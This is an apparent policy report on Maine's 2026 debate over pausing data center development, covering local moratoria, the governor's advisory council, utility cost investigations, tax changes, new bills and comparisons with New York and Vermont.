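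Low thresholds can also cover facilities that nobody objects to. Town leaders in Brunswick said a small data center already there, owned by the internet company FirstLight, had caused no trouble. The town therefore applied its pause only to new or expanded data centers, so FirstLight could keep operating but might not have been able to expand.

Wiscasset's revised draft dropped its size thresholds and instead defined data centers more carefully. The definition began with nearly the same wording as LD 307's but excluded equipment incidental to a business whose main activity is not computing. This would clearly exempt a hospital's server room, which LD 307 could exclude only by size. But the exclusion had no size limit, so a bank or retailer might have argued that even a very large data center for its own use was incidental to its main business.

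### What towns do during a pause

A pause gives a town time to write permanent rules. Bangor's Ordinance 26-138, which the city council adopted shortly before the veto, shows how this works. *Maine Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local measures, describes the main parts:

- **Legal ground.** The ordinance cites the second reason in section 4356, that existing rules are inadequate.
- **Findings.** The city faced sudden development pressure and had no standards specific to data centers. The ordinance also raises concerns about electricity, water, wastewater, pollution, noise, land and the effect on neighbors.
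- **Term.** The pause is described as lasting 180 days, but the text repeals it on August 9, 2026, or earlier if replacement rules are ready.
- **Work to be done.** The city must draft amendments to its Land Development Code, along with related standards, before new applications can proceed.

Bangor's findings fit the legal ground fairly well. WABI's *Bangor passes 180-day moratorium on data center development* (2026) reports the city's statement that its ordinances did not adequately address data centers because it had not anticipated the pressure to build them. This explains why Bangor needed time, but it is weaker evidence of serious harm, since the inventory included no particular project whose effects the city could measure.

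The end date, August 9, is only 118 days after the April 13 vote but exactly 180 days after February 10. The council may have backdated the start to cover earlier applications, which would have left it about two months less to write rules. Scarborough would have faced the same tradeoff if its 180 days ran from April 1, since its pause would have ended in late September.

The ordinance leaves the content of the new rules to the city. Other towns' plans suggest what those rules might include. Fellows wanted noise and light requirements in Scarborough. Sanford set up a task force to recommend regulations, and Buck expected the rules to address resource use, noise and site design. Westbrook had defined "data center" in its code in 2019 but had no site standards for one. Mayor David Morse wanted a policy on where the city would allow data centers, if at all.

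After staff finish a draft, the council or town meeting still has to adopt it. If the pause ends before then, the old rules apply again to any new application. A town that needs more time must extend the pause before it ends and be able to show the progress it has made.

### The limits of local pauses

A 180-day pause may not delay a large project much. It stops the town's permits but does not bind state agencies or electric utilities. A developer could apply for a state wastewater license and ask the utility for a grid study while waiting for the town. The state's review takes longer than 180 days, so the local pause might end before the state decides.

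Towns that hope the state will take over could also see their moratoria expire before a new state law takes effect. Brunswick councilor Richard Ellis called the local measures "kind of a stopgap" until the legislature could act, Maine Morning Star reported. A 180-day pause that began on November 3 would end on May 2, 2027, but an ordinary state law passed that spring might not take effect until mid-September. One extension would cover the gap, but each town would have to show that its own work was moving forward.

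Small towns may find it difficult to write permanent rules for data centers. Copying another town's moratorium is easy and probably sensible. Dixfield got its proposed ordinance from its lawyers, and the wording matched Brunswick's. Permanent rules take more local work because a noise limit or water requirement that suits one site may not suit another. A resident of Wiscasset had questioned whether the planning board should study data centers and propose ordinance changes, and the town's revised draft removed some wording that gave the board that job. The town could draw on guidance that a state advisory council was preparing, but someone in town would still have to adapt it.

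A town could not control regional electricity prices even with more staff. A draft in Wiscasset listed ratepayers among those a data center could burden, according to Wiscasset Newspaper's *Wiscasset selectman suggests town vote on temp ban on data centers*. But if the developer moved to the next town, a pause would not protect ratepayers from higher supply prices, and Wiscasset would receive none of the property tax.

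John Blais, Lewiston's acting economic development director, told The Maine Monitor that developers who heard about the city's "rigid public process" were "moving on to other communities," though his remark does not establish that any of them went elsewhere in Maine. Bucksport's quick response to developers' visits suggests that a town can sometimes act before a project arrives. Towns that need a popular vote are more exposed to projects that arrive before a moratorium takes effect, unless they make it retroactive.

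Jay, which had the state's most prominent data center plan, also had no local moratorium. Town officials wanted the project and had said that Jay's land-use rules did not require local approval for it, so a pause on land-use permits would have had little effect.

### The case for leaving the decision to towns

Jay is also the strongest example in favor of local control. The town wanted the data center to replace jobs and tax revenue it had lost with the mill. Under LD 307, the town's support would have made no difference until November 2027. Without the law, Jay could welcome a data center while North Berwick banned them.

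The local ordinances varied in ways that a statewide rule could not easily match. Sanford wanted rules but still hoped for development, Brunswick wanted to leave its existing data center alone, and Hampden thought it could manage without a moratorium. Voters in one town can also reverse a decision without waiting for the legislature.

Some residents thought even a temporary pause was a mistake. Ed Polewarczyk of Wiscasset told the selectboard that a data center would greatly reduce property taxes for people who were struggling to pay them. He said a moratorium "starts off by saying, 'We don't want you,'" and that developers would walk away. A town can weigh that risk against its own need for revenue, while a statewide freeze imposes the same delay on every town, regardless of need.

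This argument depends on towns knowing enough to decide. Jay's developers offered to brief local officials on the day the newspaper story appeared, so the town had little time to study the project before it began supporting the plan. Dana Colihan of the environmental group Slingshot said pauses help prevent data centers from being planned without public input. Joe Oliva similarly told WBUR (2026) that the two groups he spoke for supported the state moratorium because they wanted "to be in early and often on the conversation."

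Many of the officials who adopted local pauses would have preferred a state law. Brink and Ellis said so, and Sachs called the lack of a statewide approach unfortunate even as she encouraged towns to act. Jay's leaders wanted to make the decision themselves, but Sanford and Brunswick acted partly because the state had not.

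## The state advisory council, its draft rules and the revived bill

Mills issued *Executive Order 5* on April 29, 2026, the day the override failed. It directed the energy department to work with the PUC on protecting ratepayers "as soon as possible." It also created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council to recommend longer-term policy by January 29, 2027. The order did not pause any permits, so developers in Jay and elsewhere could continue. Mills wrote that the state should reduce the risks "without precluding or delaying responsible ongoing local efforts and development activities."

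### Who sits on the council

The Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council* describes a 15-person body, while the Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3* (2026) gives the number of members as 17. The order has 15 entries, but one covers both Central Maine Power and Versant Power and another calls for at least two private companies, so the council has 17 people.

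Mills largely copied the council in LD 307 and added three seats:

| | Council in LD 307 | Mills's council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 14, including the chair | 17, including two co-chairs |
| Higher education | No seat | University of Maine |
| Companies other than utilities | No seat | Two seats |
| State planning | Office of Community Affairs | Governor's Office of Policy Innovation and the Future |
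| Minimum number of meetings | Five | None |
| Public comment on the draft | Required | Not required |
| Report due | February 1, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |

The commissioners of energy and environmental protection co-chair the council. They could fill its two company seats with large electricity customers, data center developers or real estate developers. They picked Brendan Arbuckle, the chief information officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute, and Bill Birney, a vice president at Penobscot General Contractors, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council's website. These choices gave business a larger role than LD 307 would have, but no member works for a data center company.

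Some members came from organizations with opposing views on a pause. Jack Shapiro's group, the Natural Resources Council of Maine, had suggested in February that legislators consider a moratorium. Nick Paquet manages a local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, which opposes moratoriums nationally.

Mills exempted the council from Maine's public records and open meetings law but asked it to work openly where practical. The council has held public meetings and posts recordings and summaries of them. Residents still can't use the law to demand its internal drafts, which is awkward because many complaints about data centers in Maine were about secrecy.

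The council will dissolve 30 days after it submits its report unless the governor extends it. Hannah Pingree, who takes office as governor in January, will make that decision. Four members run departments or offices under the governor, so she could also replace them before the report is due.

### The PUC's investigation

Mills gave the energy department three aims: to protect customers from higher supply costs, to protect them from higher transmission and distribution costs and stranded assets, and to make data centers bear the full costs they cause. She limited all three to what existing law allows.

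In her May 20 letter to the PUC, Acting Commissioner Celina Cunningham of the Maine Department of Energy Resources asked the PUC to start with transmission and distribution costs and stranded assets while her department examined supply costs. The department would also study the risk of building too many power plants for data centers that never arrive, which could leave other customers paying for the plants.

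Cunningham wanted to know how current rates divide costs among customers, both the cost of the existing grid (embedded costs) and the extra cost of serving someone new (marginal costs).

She also asked about protections in case a data center leaves early or uses less power than planned, including minimum contract lengths, exit fees, minimum charges and financial guarantees. If utilities wanted to keep any of this information confidential, she thought the public should be told why.

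The PUC responded by opening docket 2026-00142, an informal investigation. The Maine Data Center Advisory Council's summary of its July 9 meeting lists the main questions:

- How many data centers might Maine get, and how large might they be?
- What new infrastructure would they need?
- Do current tariffs, connection rules and financial guarantees protect other customers well enough?
- What new processes or reforms would help?

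The PUC asked for comments by June 29 but said it would consider later ones. On June 26, Acadia Center (2026), a clean energy advocacy group, filed joint comments with the Natural Resources Council of Maine. The comments focused on subjects including clean energy and innovation by utilities.

Advocates can suggest policies in their comments, but only the utilities can give a full count of the data centers that have asked them for service. That count would help show whether large projects were coming, as LD 307's supporters had said.

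The investigation can't protect anyone by itself, because the PUC would still have to approve a tariff or a contract to change what a data center pays. The PUC's chair, Philip Bartlett, told the council in July that the state should avoid siting a data center before it fully understands the costs. By October, Bartlett had left and Patrick Scully was acting chair.

On supply costs, Cunningham planned to argue for Maine customers before ISO New England and in a case federal regulators had opened in June on ISO New England's rules for large loads. ISO New England and the region's transmission owners intended to ask for a 90-day delay in that case, so Maine has little control over when the case might bring customers any protection.

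### The tax law

Maine did enact one financial restriction on data centers in 2026, LD 713, which excludes new ones from the Business Equipment Tax Exemption and the Dirigo Business Incentive. The equipment exemption mattered more to towns, because a data center's servers can be worth more than its building.

Without LD 713, Lewiston would have received $798,000 a year from the rejected MillCompute project. Of that, $333,000 was real estate tax and $465,000 was state money in place of tax on the company's equipment. Under LD 713, MillCompute would have owed the full equipment tax of about $930,000, raising the city's total to about $1.26 million and saving the state $465,000. This assumes that the company would still have wanted to come and that the city would not have returned the equipment tax too.

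LD 713 covers only those two programs. A town could still return real estate taxes to a developer, as Lewiston had intended to do.

The Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026) published slides for its August 13 meeting that support taxing the equipment. Alex Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory cited an estimate by Good Jobs First, which tracks business subsidies, that states with sales and property tax breaks for data centers gave up about $2 million per permanent job. Hubbard also noted that operators replace servers every three to five years. These replacements restore the taxable value, so a town's revenue need not shrink toward zero as the first machines age.

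But a town might not keep all the tax revenue it collects, because Maine's school funding formula treats a larger tax base as a greater ability to pay and raises the share of school costs that the town must cover. This would reduce the savings that officials predicted in Sanford and Jay, and each town would have to calculate by how much.

### What the council heard from June to November

The council held its first meeting on June 3 and then spent one meeting each on the environment, energy and economic development. By mid-August it had received more than 800 survey responses from over 150 towns. Respondents chose to take part, so the surveys are better evidence of the questions that concerned residents had than of statewide opinion.

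#### Environment

At the June 23 meeting, Melanie Loyzim, the environmental commissioner, said state and federal laws already covered construction, wetlands, habitat, water withdrawals, wastewater, air emissions, noise and waste. Several members agreed that the existing rules were comprehensive, and one warned the council to confirm that any gap was real before adding more regulation.

Others thought data centers might need their own rules because the federal government had recently weakened environmental protections. DEP staff replied that Maine's rules did not depend on federal ones. For example, the state has its own definition of protected waters, which includes groundwater, so it kept its authority when the federal definition changed.

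Members suggested making the permit process clearer and considering requirements for noise, water use, cooling fluids and infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. Requirements for cooling fluids would matter most for a design like the one planned at Loring.

Strict limits on data centers' water use could conflict with energy goals by raising their electricity use. Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told the council that evaporative cooling uses less electricity but more water than closed-loop systems. A single statewide limit would be hard to set well because it might do more harm than good where water is plentiful and the grid has little spare capacity.

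#### Energy

On July 9 the council discussed electricity, the area where Maine's existing rules were weakest. Hoffman said data centers used 4.7 percent of the country's electricity in 2024 and might use 11.8 percent by 2030. Electricity demand in Maine had fallen over two decades.

Members doubted that an ordinary tariff would be enough. One pointed out that tariffs usually apply everywhere a utility operates, but the same data center could help ratepayers in one place and hurt them in another. One proposal was a size threshold above which a project would automatically get a special rate review. That would give the PUC a reason to examine a project like Jay's, which might otherwise never come before it.

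The council also discussed requiring data centers to supply their own generation, or specifically new clean generation. One member asked whether the power plant could be elsewhere, even in another state. PUC staff said it depended on the location, because a distant plant might need several transmission upgrades and would not solve local reliability problems. A plant closer to the data center, though not necessarily on the same site, might work better.

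A requirement to cut power use during shortages could help sooner, because nobody would have to build a power plant first. Its value would depend on the type of data center. One that trains AI models could probably pause for a few hours more easily than one that answers users' requests.

#### Economic development

Before the August 13 meeting, residents asked whether the state could ban nondisclosure agreements that hide deal terms, require hearings before towns sign anything, and make community benefit agreements mandatory. Only 25 people commented, but their questions closely matched the problems in Wiscasset and Lewiston.

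Hubbard's evidence suggested that a small town can negotiate a good agreement. Byron, New York, with fewer than 3,000 people, secured about $25 million over 20 years, while some larger places got far less. He also described a less drastic option than banning nondisclosure agreements. Pima County, Arizona, now gives the public 90 days' notice before its supervisors vote on anything negotiated under one, whereas Lewiston residents had less than a week.

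The evidence on jobs was mixed. Hubbard cited a Brookings Institution study of 770 facilities, which found that employment, including jobs at other local businesses, rose by 4 to 5 percent over five or six years in counties that got their first large data center. The study also found that simpler methods of estimating the effect exaggerated it about threefold, and Hubbard said claims of thousands of permanent jobs had not held up.

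Hubbard's best example of a town that benefited was Quincy, Washington, which has about 8,000 people and has hosted data centers for two decades. Seven facilities pay 57 percent of its local taxes and helped fund a $65 million high school. The town's poverty rate fell from 29 to 13 percent, though Hubbard acknowledged that other things changed over those years. Quincy is only one example of what is possible for a small town, and it was chosen for its long record.

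#### The listening sessions

The council held two online listening sessions, on the afternoon of August 27 and the evening of September 1, and accepted written comments from August 25 through September 2. News From The States reported that one speaker, Brenner, compared the rush to build data centers with the earlier rush to build large solar projects. Brenner said "Maine does not need to start from scratch" and suggested using the farmland protections that legislators passed for solar development in 2023 as a model.

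Representative Melanie Sachs, who also spoke, said that Maine could not rely on federal regulations and that developers should have to undergo a thorough environmental review. DEP staff had already partly answered her point about federal regulations at the June meeting.

The council discussed policy options on September 9 and began refining possible recommendations on October 7. It scheduled another meeting for November 12. By then, members and residents had raised at least these options:

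| Option | Who would have to comply or act | Cost or harm it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Special rate contract or large-load tariff | Data center, utility and PUC | New lines and stranded assets |
| New generation, possibly clean | Data center | Higher supply prices, emissions |
| Cutting use when power is short | Data center | Price spikes and unreliable supply |
| Limits on noise, water use and cooling fluids | Data center and DEP | Harm to neighbors and to water |
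| Limits on nondisclosure agreements, earlier hearings | Towns and developers | Late or missing information |
| Binding community benefit agreement | Developer and town | Local costs without lasting local benefits |
| Training and resources for reviewing projects | State | Weak local review |

Only the second and third options deal directly with supply prices.

### The draft recommendations

The council released its draft report in early December. Its recommendations cover environmental, energy and economic issues, according to *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections* (Budion, 2026). *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek.

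The council can only recommend these rules. Legislators would have to pass a law to change taxes or create new legal duties, while the PUC and the DEP could adopt some measures under their existing powers.

Removing incentives would continue what legislators started with LD 713. It is meant to reduce the risk that a town or the state gives up more in taxes than a data center brings in. If developers choose Maine for its cold climate or old industrial sites, they would come anyway, and the state would lose little. But Maine already has expensive power and slow permits, so higher taxes might lead a developer comparing several states to build elsewhere, and Maine would collect nothing from that project. This matters most for towns like Jay, which could not keep Sentinel and had not offered it a local tax deal.

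The radio host Matt Gagnon questioned whether data centers should be treated differently from other industries, in a program described by WGAN's *Maine's Data Center Debate* (2026). A council member had asked in July whether the state could distinguish data centers from other large loads that matter to Maine's economy. Gagnon's challenge is reasonable, because a 30-megawatt factory and a 30-megawatt data center that run at the same hours put the same strain on the grid. The fairest rule on electricity costs would probably apply to any new customer above a certain size.

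Incentives differ from electricity rates because they are meant to produce public benefits, mainly jobs. Hubbard told the council that data centers create fewer jobs per megawatt than other industrial users. The state can therefore justify offering them less tax relief than factories, even if both pay the same electricity rates.

The public can comment until 5 p.m. on December 11. The council scheduled a one-hour meeting for December 10, so some comments will probably arrive after it. The final report is due seven weeks later, and the council could add another meeting before then.

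### The two new bills

*Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers* (Butts, 2026) describes the bills that two Democrats announced on November 12 for the new legislature, which was due to convene on December 2. Senator Nicole Grohoski of Ellsworth has resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307. Sophie Warren of Scarborough, who was moving from the House to the Senate, has submitted a bill to turn the advisory council's main recommendations into law.

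Grohoski left out the study council because Mills had already created one. Her bill brings back LD 307's moratorium language, which had no exemption for Jay, and keeps its end date of November 1, 2027. It also adds an emergency preamble, which would let the law take effect immediately.

Without the preamble, the bill would accomplish very little. An ordinary law would take effect in mid-September if legislators adjourned on their statutory date of June 16, and the freeze would be almost over:

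| When the freeze begins | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| February 1, 2027, as an emergency law | 9 months |
| April 1, as an emergency law | 7 months |
| June 16, as an emergency law | 4½ months |
| Mid-September, as an ordinary law | Less than 7 weeks |

LD 307 would have given the state 15 months. Legislators could restore some of that time by setting a later end date, but that would weaken Grohoski's claim to be reviving the same short pause and give developers more reason to fear repeated extensions.

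The two bills would work best together, because Grohoski wants "breathing room" to write regulations and Warren's bill is meant to supply them. Warren said her bill would put ratepayers first, protect water and land, and ensure that projects create well-paid jobs and benefit their communities. If it passed as an ordinary law and legislators adjourned on time, it could take effect about six weeks before the freeze ended. Any detailed rules that an agency had to write would probably take longer, so developers might be able to apply before they were ready.

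An early freeze might delay the Jay project only briefly. Under LD 307's wording, the DEP could keep reviewing any of JGT2's November applications that it had already accepted. If that review ended between early June and early August, JGT2 would have to wait three to five months longer for its permits. The effect on its search for tenants could be more serious.

### The votes an emergency law needs

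The two-thirds requirement for an emergency law counts every elected member, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. LD 307 never came close in the House:

| Chamber | Seats | Votes needed | Most votes for LD 307 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 151 | 101 | 83 | 18 |
| Senate | 35 | 24 | 21 | 3 |

The November election changed the legislature's membership, so these votes are only a rough guide to future ones. They suggest that Grohoski needs considerably more Republican support than LD 307 had, though she said she was confident of "united, bipartisan support."

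Exempting projects like Jay's, the obvious way to attract more votes, would not have attracted enough in the last House. On April 6, 82 members voted for the bill, and another ten opposed it but wanted exemptions. Their combined 92 votes would have been nine short of the 101 needed, and exemptions might have lost some of the 82.

An emergency bill could also face a legal challenge. Maine's constitution bars emergency laws, but not ordinary ones, from infringing towns' right of home rule, and a developer could argue that a ban on local approvals infringes that right. The state could answer that a large data center affects the grid far beyond one town, so approving it is not a purely local matter.

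If Grohoski could not win a two-thirds vote, legislators could remove the preamble and pass the bill by a simple majority. They would then have to accept a freeze of a few weeks or choose a later end date.

### Pingree's position

A veto is less likely than it was in April. Pingree said during the campaign that she would have signed LD 307, even though it had no exemption for Jay. Her "testing ground" remark in November, which Valigra reported, also suggests she would not insist on such an exemption.

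These statements are strong evidence that Pingree favors a temporary pause, but they don't commit her to signing Grohoski's bill. She will have the council's final report by the end of January and could decide that permanent rules are more useful than a freeze that would expire within months. Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters supports both permanent rules and a freeze.

Pingree's support also can't replace the missing votes, because a governor's signature doesn't lower the two-thirds requirement for a law that takes effect at once. Mills could have given Maine a 15-month moratorium by signing a bill that had passed with simple majorities. To get even nine months, Pingree would need 101 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate by the beginning of February.

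## What other states and the industry did after Maine's vote

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide pause on large data centers, but New York was the first state to put one into force. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did so by executive order on July 14, 2026, less than three months after Mills's veto. Beyond the timing, there is little evidence that Maine set a precedent. Most of the states that considered a moratorium in 2026, including New York, had a bill before Maine voted, and New York had strong reasons of its own to act.

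### Moratorium bills before and after April 14

The most widely quoted counts of states with moratorium bills came from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state legislators, and Good Jobs First, a subsidy watchdog. NCSL (2026) had found bills in six states by February 10. Its count was 14 on June 2, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*, and 15 by July, when legislative staff cited it in a memo, the North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026). Good Jobs First had found bills in at least 11 states by March 6, according to News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026). Its list soon grew to 12 with Pennsylvania, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma is among 12 states considering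 data center bans* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | States with moratorium bills | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| February 10 | 6 | NCSL |
| March 6 | At least 11 | Good Jobs First |
| Later in March | At least 12 | Good Jobs First |
| June 2 | 14 | NCSL |
| July | 15 | NCSL |

Good Jobs First's lists left out Maine, where the energy committee had endorsed a pause on March 5. Including Maine, at least 13 states had moratorium bills before the final vote on April 14. Only Minnesota and Delaware first appear on later lists, and the March counts may have missed their bills.

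The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy center in Albany, wrote in June that eight more states had proposed moratoria since its brief in May. Its table adds only seven, and six of those were already on Good Jobs First's March lists, so most of the increase came from the institute noticing older bills.

Only Maine's and New York's moratorium bills passed. By July, proposals had failed in Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Wisconsin, according to the North Dakota Legislature. A Vermont bill to pause AI data centers of 100 megawatts or more until 2030 died when the legislature's two-year term ended in May. None of the other six states with such bills had enacted a moratorium by July.

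The bills also differed too much to be copies of Maine's. The Rockefeller Institute found size thresholds from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Oklahoma, and several bills had none. Michigan's pause would have ended in April 2027 and Oklahoma's in November 2029. New York's bill shared Maine's 20-megawatt threshold, but New England's grid forecast and a Vermont bill on data center contracts also used that figure, so New York didn't necessarily borrow it from Maine.

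### New York's bill

Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles introduced New York's first data center moratorium bill on February 6, according to Food & Water Watch's *NY Legislators Introduce Strongest Data Center Moratorium Bill in the Country* (2026). Representative Sachs proposed adding a moratorium to Maine's LD 307 six days later.

Advocates in New York wanted a three-year halt. WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise and "more of an omnibus bill" that combined several proposals. Senator Kristen Gonzalez of Queens and Assemblymember Didi Barrett sponsored the bill, S10642, the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

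New York's bill appeared late on June 1 and passed on June 4, in the last hours of the session. The Senate voted 44–16 and the Assembly 102–39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Both majorities exceeded two-thirds of the members voting, a share LD 307 never reached in either chamber in Maine.

S10642 would stop new state permits for data centers with a peak load of more than 20 megawatts for one year. It would also write lasting rules into law, where LD 307 left nearly everything to a study council. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists the main ones:

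- For data centers over 20 megawatts, separate rate classes for electricity and water, and required investments in the host community.
- For those over 5 megawatts, energy efficiency goals, union-scale ("prevailing") wages for construction workers and American-made iron and steel.
- A public hearing in the host community before the state approves any future permit.

Developers would have to give 30 days' notice of that hearing and disclose the project's expected energy use, water use, wastewater and financial benefits.

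New York's Department of Environmental Conservation would also have to study data centers' effects statewide. The North Dakota Legislature says the report must be ready before the pause ends, but the Rockefeller Institute says it is due no sooner than 18 months after the bill becomes law. If the institute is right, the pause, which was meant to allow time for the study, could end at least six months before the study is finished. Under LD 307, Maine's council would have reported nine months before the state's freeze ended.

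### Hochul's executive order

Hochul had not signed S10642 when she issued Executive Order 62 on July 14. Her office said she chose an order so she could act quickly while she reviewed the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Becomes First State to Impose Data Center Moratorium*.

The order applies to data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, it directs the environmental department to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications to build or expand these data centers. Meanwhile, the Department of Public Service will write a generic environmental impact statement, a single study of the likely effects of many similar projects.

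New York's moratorium pauses only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse on their own judgment. Developers whose applications the department had already deemed complete can still get permits, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). The governor's office described a pause of up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) points out that the order contains no such limit.

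Some outlets confused the order with the bill, S10642. Tom's Hardware reported in *New York enacts one-year data center ban* that Hochul had signed the bill. Signing it would also have put data centers between 20 and 50 megawatts on hold and made the new rate classes and labor standards law. The order only directs the state to study and develop such rules.

S10642 had not yet reached Governor Hochul's desk on December 2, when Gonzalez attended a rally for it, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul has ten days to act once the bill arrives, and New York governors often agree with legislators on when that will be, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The long wait therefore does not necessarily mean that she opposes it. She can sign the bill, veto it or sign it on the condition that legislators later amend it. Gonzalez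 said during debate that she expected amendments.

| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's S10642 | New York's Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Vetoed April 24 | Passed June 4, unsigned | In force since July 14 |
| Threshold | 20 MW or more | More than 20 MW | 50 MW or more |
| Length | About 15 months, to November 1, 2027 | One year from signing | Up to a year, but no limit in the text |
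| Approvals on hold | Town, state agency and quasi-independent agency | State permits | Discretionary state environmental permits |
| Exemptions | None for a project at or above the threshold | None in published summaries | Applications already deemed complete |
| Accompanying rules | Study council | Hearings, disclosure, rate classes, and efficiency, labor and community rules | Impact study, with rules for agencies to develop |

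If Hochul signed the bill in mid-December 2026, its pause would last until mid-December 2027. That is about five months after a one-year order would end and about six weeks after the end date in LD 307.

Her order, if applied in Maine, would have stopped new state permits for the Jay and Sanford projects, but not for the 24 megawatts first planned in Lewiston or the 26 megawatts arranged at Loring. Towns could have kept issuing their own approvals.

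Hochul's order resembles the halt to state permits that Sachs suggested in April. She reduced the legal doubt about such an order by pausing only discretionary permits and incomplete applications. A Maine governor would have to find similar discretion in Maine's permit laws, but would not need a two-thirds vote.

### Why New York acted

New York faced far more proposed construction than Maine did. Gonzalez counted 28 large data centers, with a combined load of 9,682 megawatts, waiting to connect to the state's grid. By May 2026, data center requests had reached nearly 12,000 megawatts, more than 8,000 of which arrived in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). ISO New England, by comparison, forecast up to 285 megawatts across six states. Its stricter rules for counting projects could hardly explain a gap this large.

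New Yorkers were also fighting particular projects. More than 350 people came to a town board meeting in Lysander, near Syracuse, on May 7 to oppose a 300-megawatt campus, and the board adopted a six-month moratorium. Near Massena, on the St. Lawrence River, residents raised concerns about a 635-megawatt proposal with 316 diesel generators. Hundreds attended a June 3 meeting about another 300-megawatt data center, at a former coke plant in Tonawanda. The Rockefeller Institute reports that the area's assemblymember, Bill Conrad, responded to that meeting by saying he would cosponsor a moratorium bill. His response is better evidence of a cause than the order in which states acted, because it ties a legislator's decision to a specific event.

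Democrats in Albany acknowledged that they needed to address voters' concerns about data centers before the November election, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. These concerns were national and predated Maine's vote. On March 6, News From The States reported that communities were increasingly worried about electricity prices and data centers' environmental effects.

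People in Albany knew about Maine's bill. On the day S10642 passed, Food & Water Watch's *NY Gov. Hochul Must Sign One-Year AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) mentioned that Maine's legislature had recently passed a similar bill. Two days earlier, WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) had mentioned Mills's veto. But when Gonzalez explained why New York needed S10642, she cited higher utility bills near data centers in Virginia and Georgia.

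Food & Water Watch may be the strongest connection between Maine and New York. It supported the pause in both states, and Gonzalez thanked it by name. In December 2025, before either state had a moratorium bill, it organized a letter calling for a national halt. A shared national campaign could have produced similar bills in both states even if neither legislature was following the other.

Maine may still have helped New York's bill slightly. Maine's legislature had passed a statewide pause in LD 307, which perhaps made New York's bill look less extreme. Mills's veto also meant that another state could still be "first in the nation", a phrase Gonzalez used to promote her bill. A New York legislator's account of deciding to support a pause because of Maine would be much better evidence of its influence than either of these.

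Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that Governor Hochul's approach, an immediate order while talks continue on a broader law, could become a model for Democrats. Maine's bill is a less useful example for other governors because it never took effect.

### Vermont's attempt to regulate without a pause

Vermont legislators tried to set permanent rules for large data centers without first imposing a moratorium. Their bill, H.727, covered data centers able to use 20 megawatts or more. It counted equipment on adjoining sites under common control, or on separate sites that operated as a single system, as one facility. A developer could not have avoided the rules by splitting a project into two 15-megawatt buildings, as might have been possible under LD 307.

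#### The contract

The final text, in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to sustainable data center deployment* (2026), would have required each data center to buy power under a "large load service equity contract" approved by the state's Public Utility Commission. The contract had to:

- last at least ten years and set a minimum payment based on the data center's expected use;
- require enough collateral to prevent stranded costs;
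- charge extra if the data center's demand exceeded its forecast;
- include plans for reducing its load, including during grid emergencies;
- insulate other customers from "all costs associated with data center deployment," including the cost of new generation and capacity.

Before approving a contract, the commission would have had to find in writing that the contract served the general good of the state, brought an economic benefit and did not harm the grid's reliability. It would also have had to find that existing or planned transmission lines could serve the data center economically, without undue harm to other customers. The commission would then have reviewed the contract at least every two years.

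These tests went further than Maine's Committee Amendment B, which did not require regulators to consider supply costs. But the promise to insulate customers from all costs would have been hard to keep for regional power prices, and a contract with a Vermont utility would not have protected customers in Maine who also paid those prices.

#### The site

An early version of Vermont's H.727 would have required data centers to get a separate certificate from the utility commission before construction. The final version instead required them to go through the state's existing land-use permit process, even in areas where other development is exempt.

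Before applying, a developer would have had to study whether the site could support renewable power, batteries and the use of waste heat to warm nearby buildings. A data center that used water for cooling would have needed a closed-loop system or one that used no more water than a closed loop. Any use of groundwater for cooling would have required a permit, even below the usual threshold of 57,600 gallons a day. Withdrawals from rivers and lakes would have had to stop during droughts.

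A data center would also have paid each year into a fund for projects that reduce fossil fuel use. The payment was 60 percent of its annual electricity use multiplied by a rate set in Vermont's renewable energy law. For a data center that drew 20 megawatts around the clock, every $10 per megawatt-hour in that rate would have added

0.6 × 175,200 × $10 = about $1.05 million a year.

#### The veto

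Vermont's data center bill, H.727, had more support than LD 307 had in Maine. It passed the Senate 26–3 and the House by a nearly unanimous voice vote, according to the Conservation Law Foundation's *Governor Scott Vetoes Bill Protecting Vermonters from Unchecked Data Center Development* (2026). Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it on May 28.

The Vermont House voted 83–52 to override the veto the next day, seven votes short of two-thirds. Vermont Business Magazine reported in *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* that all 52 Republicans present sided with Scott, so some who had let the bill through on a voice vote presumably changed sides. Kathleen James, who chairs the House energy committee, wrote in *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto* that it was the last day of the legislative term and the bill died.

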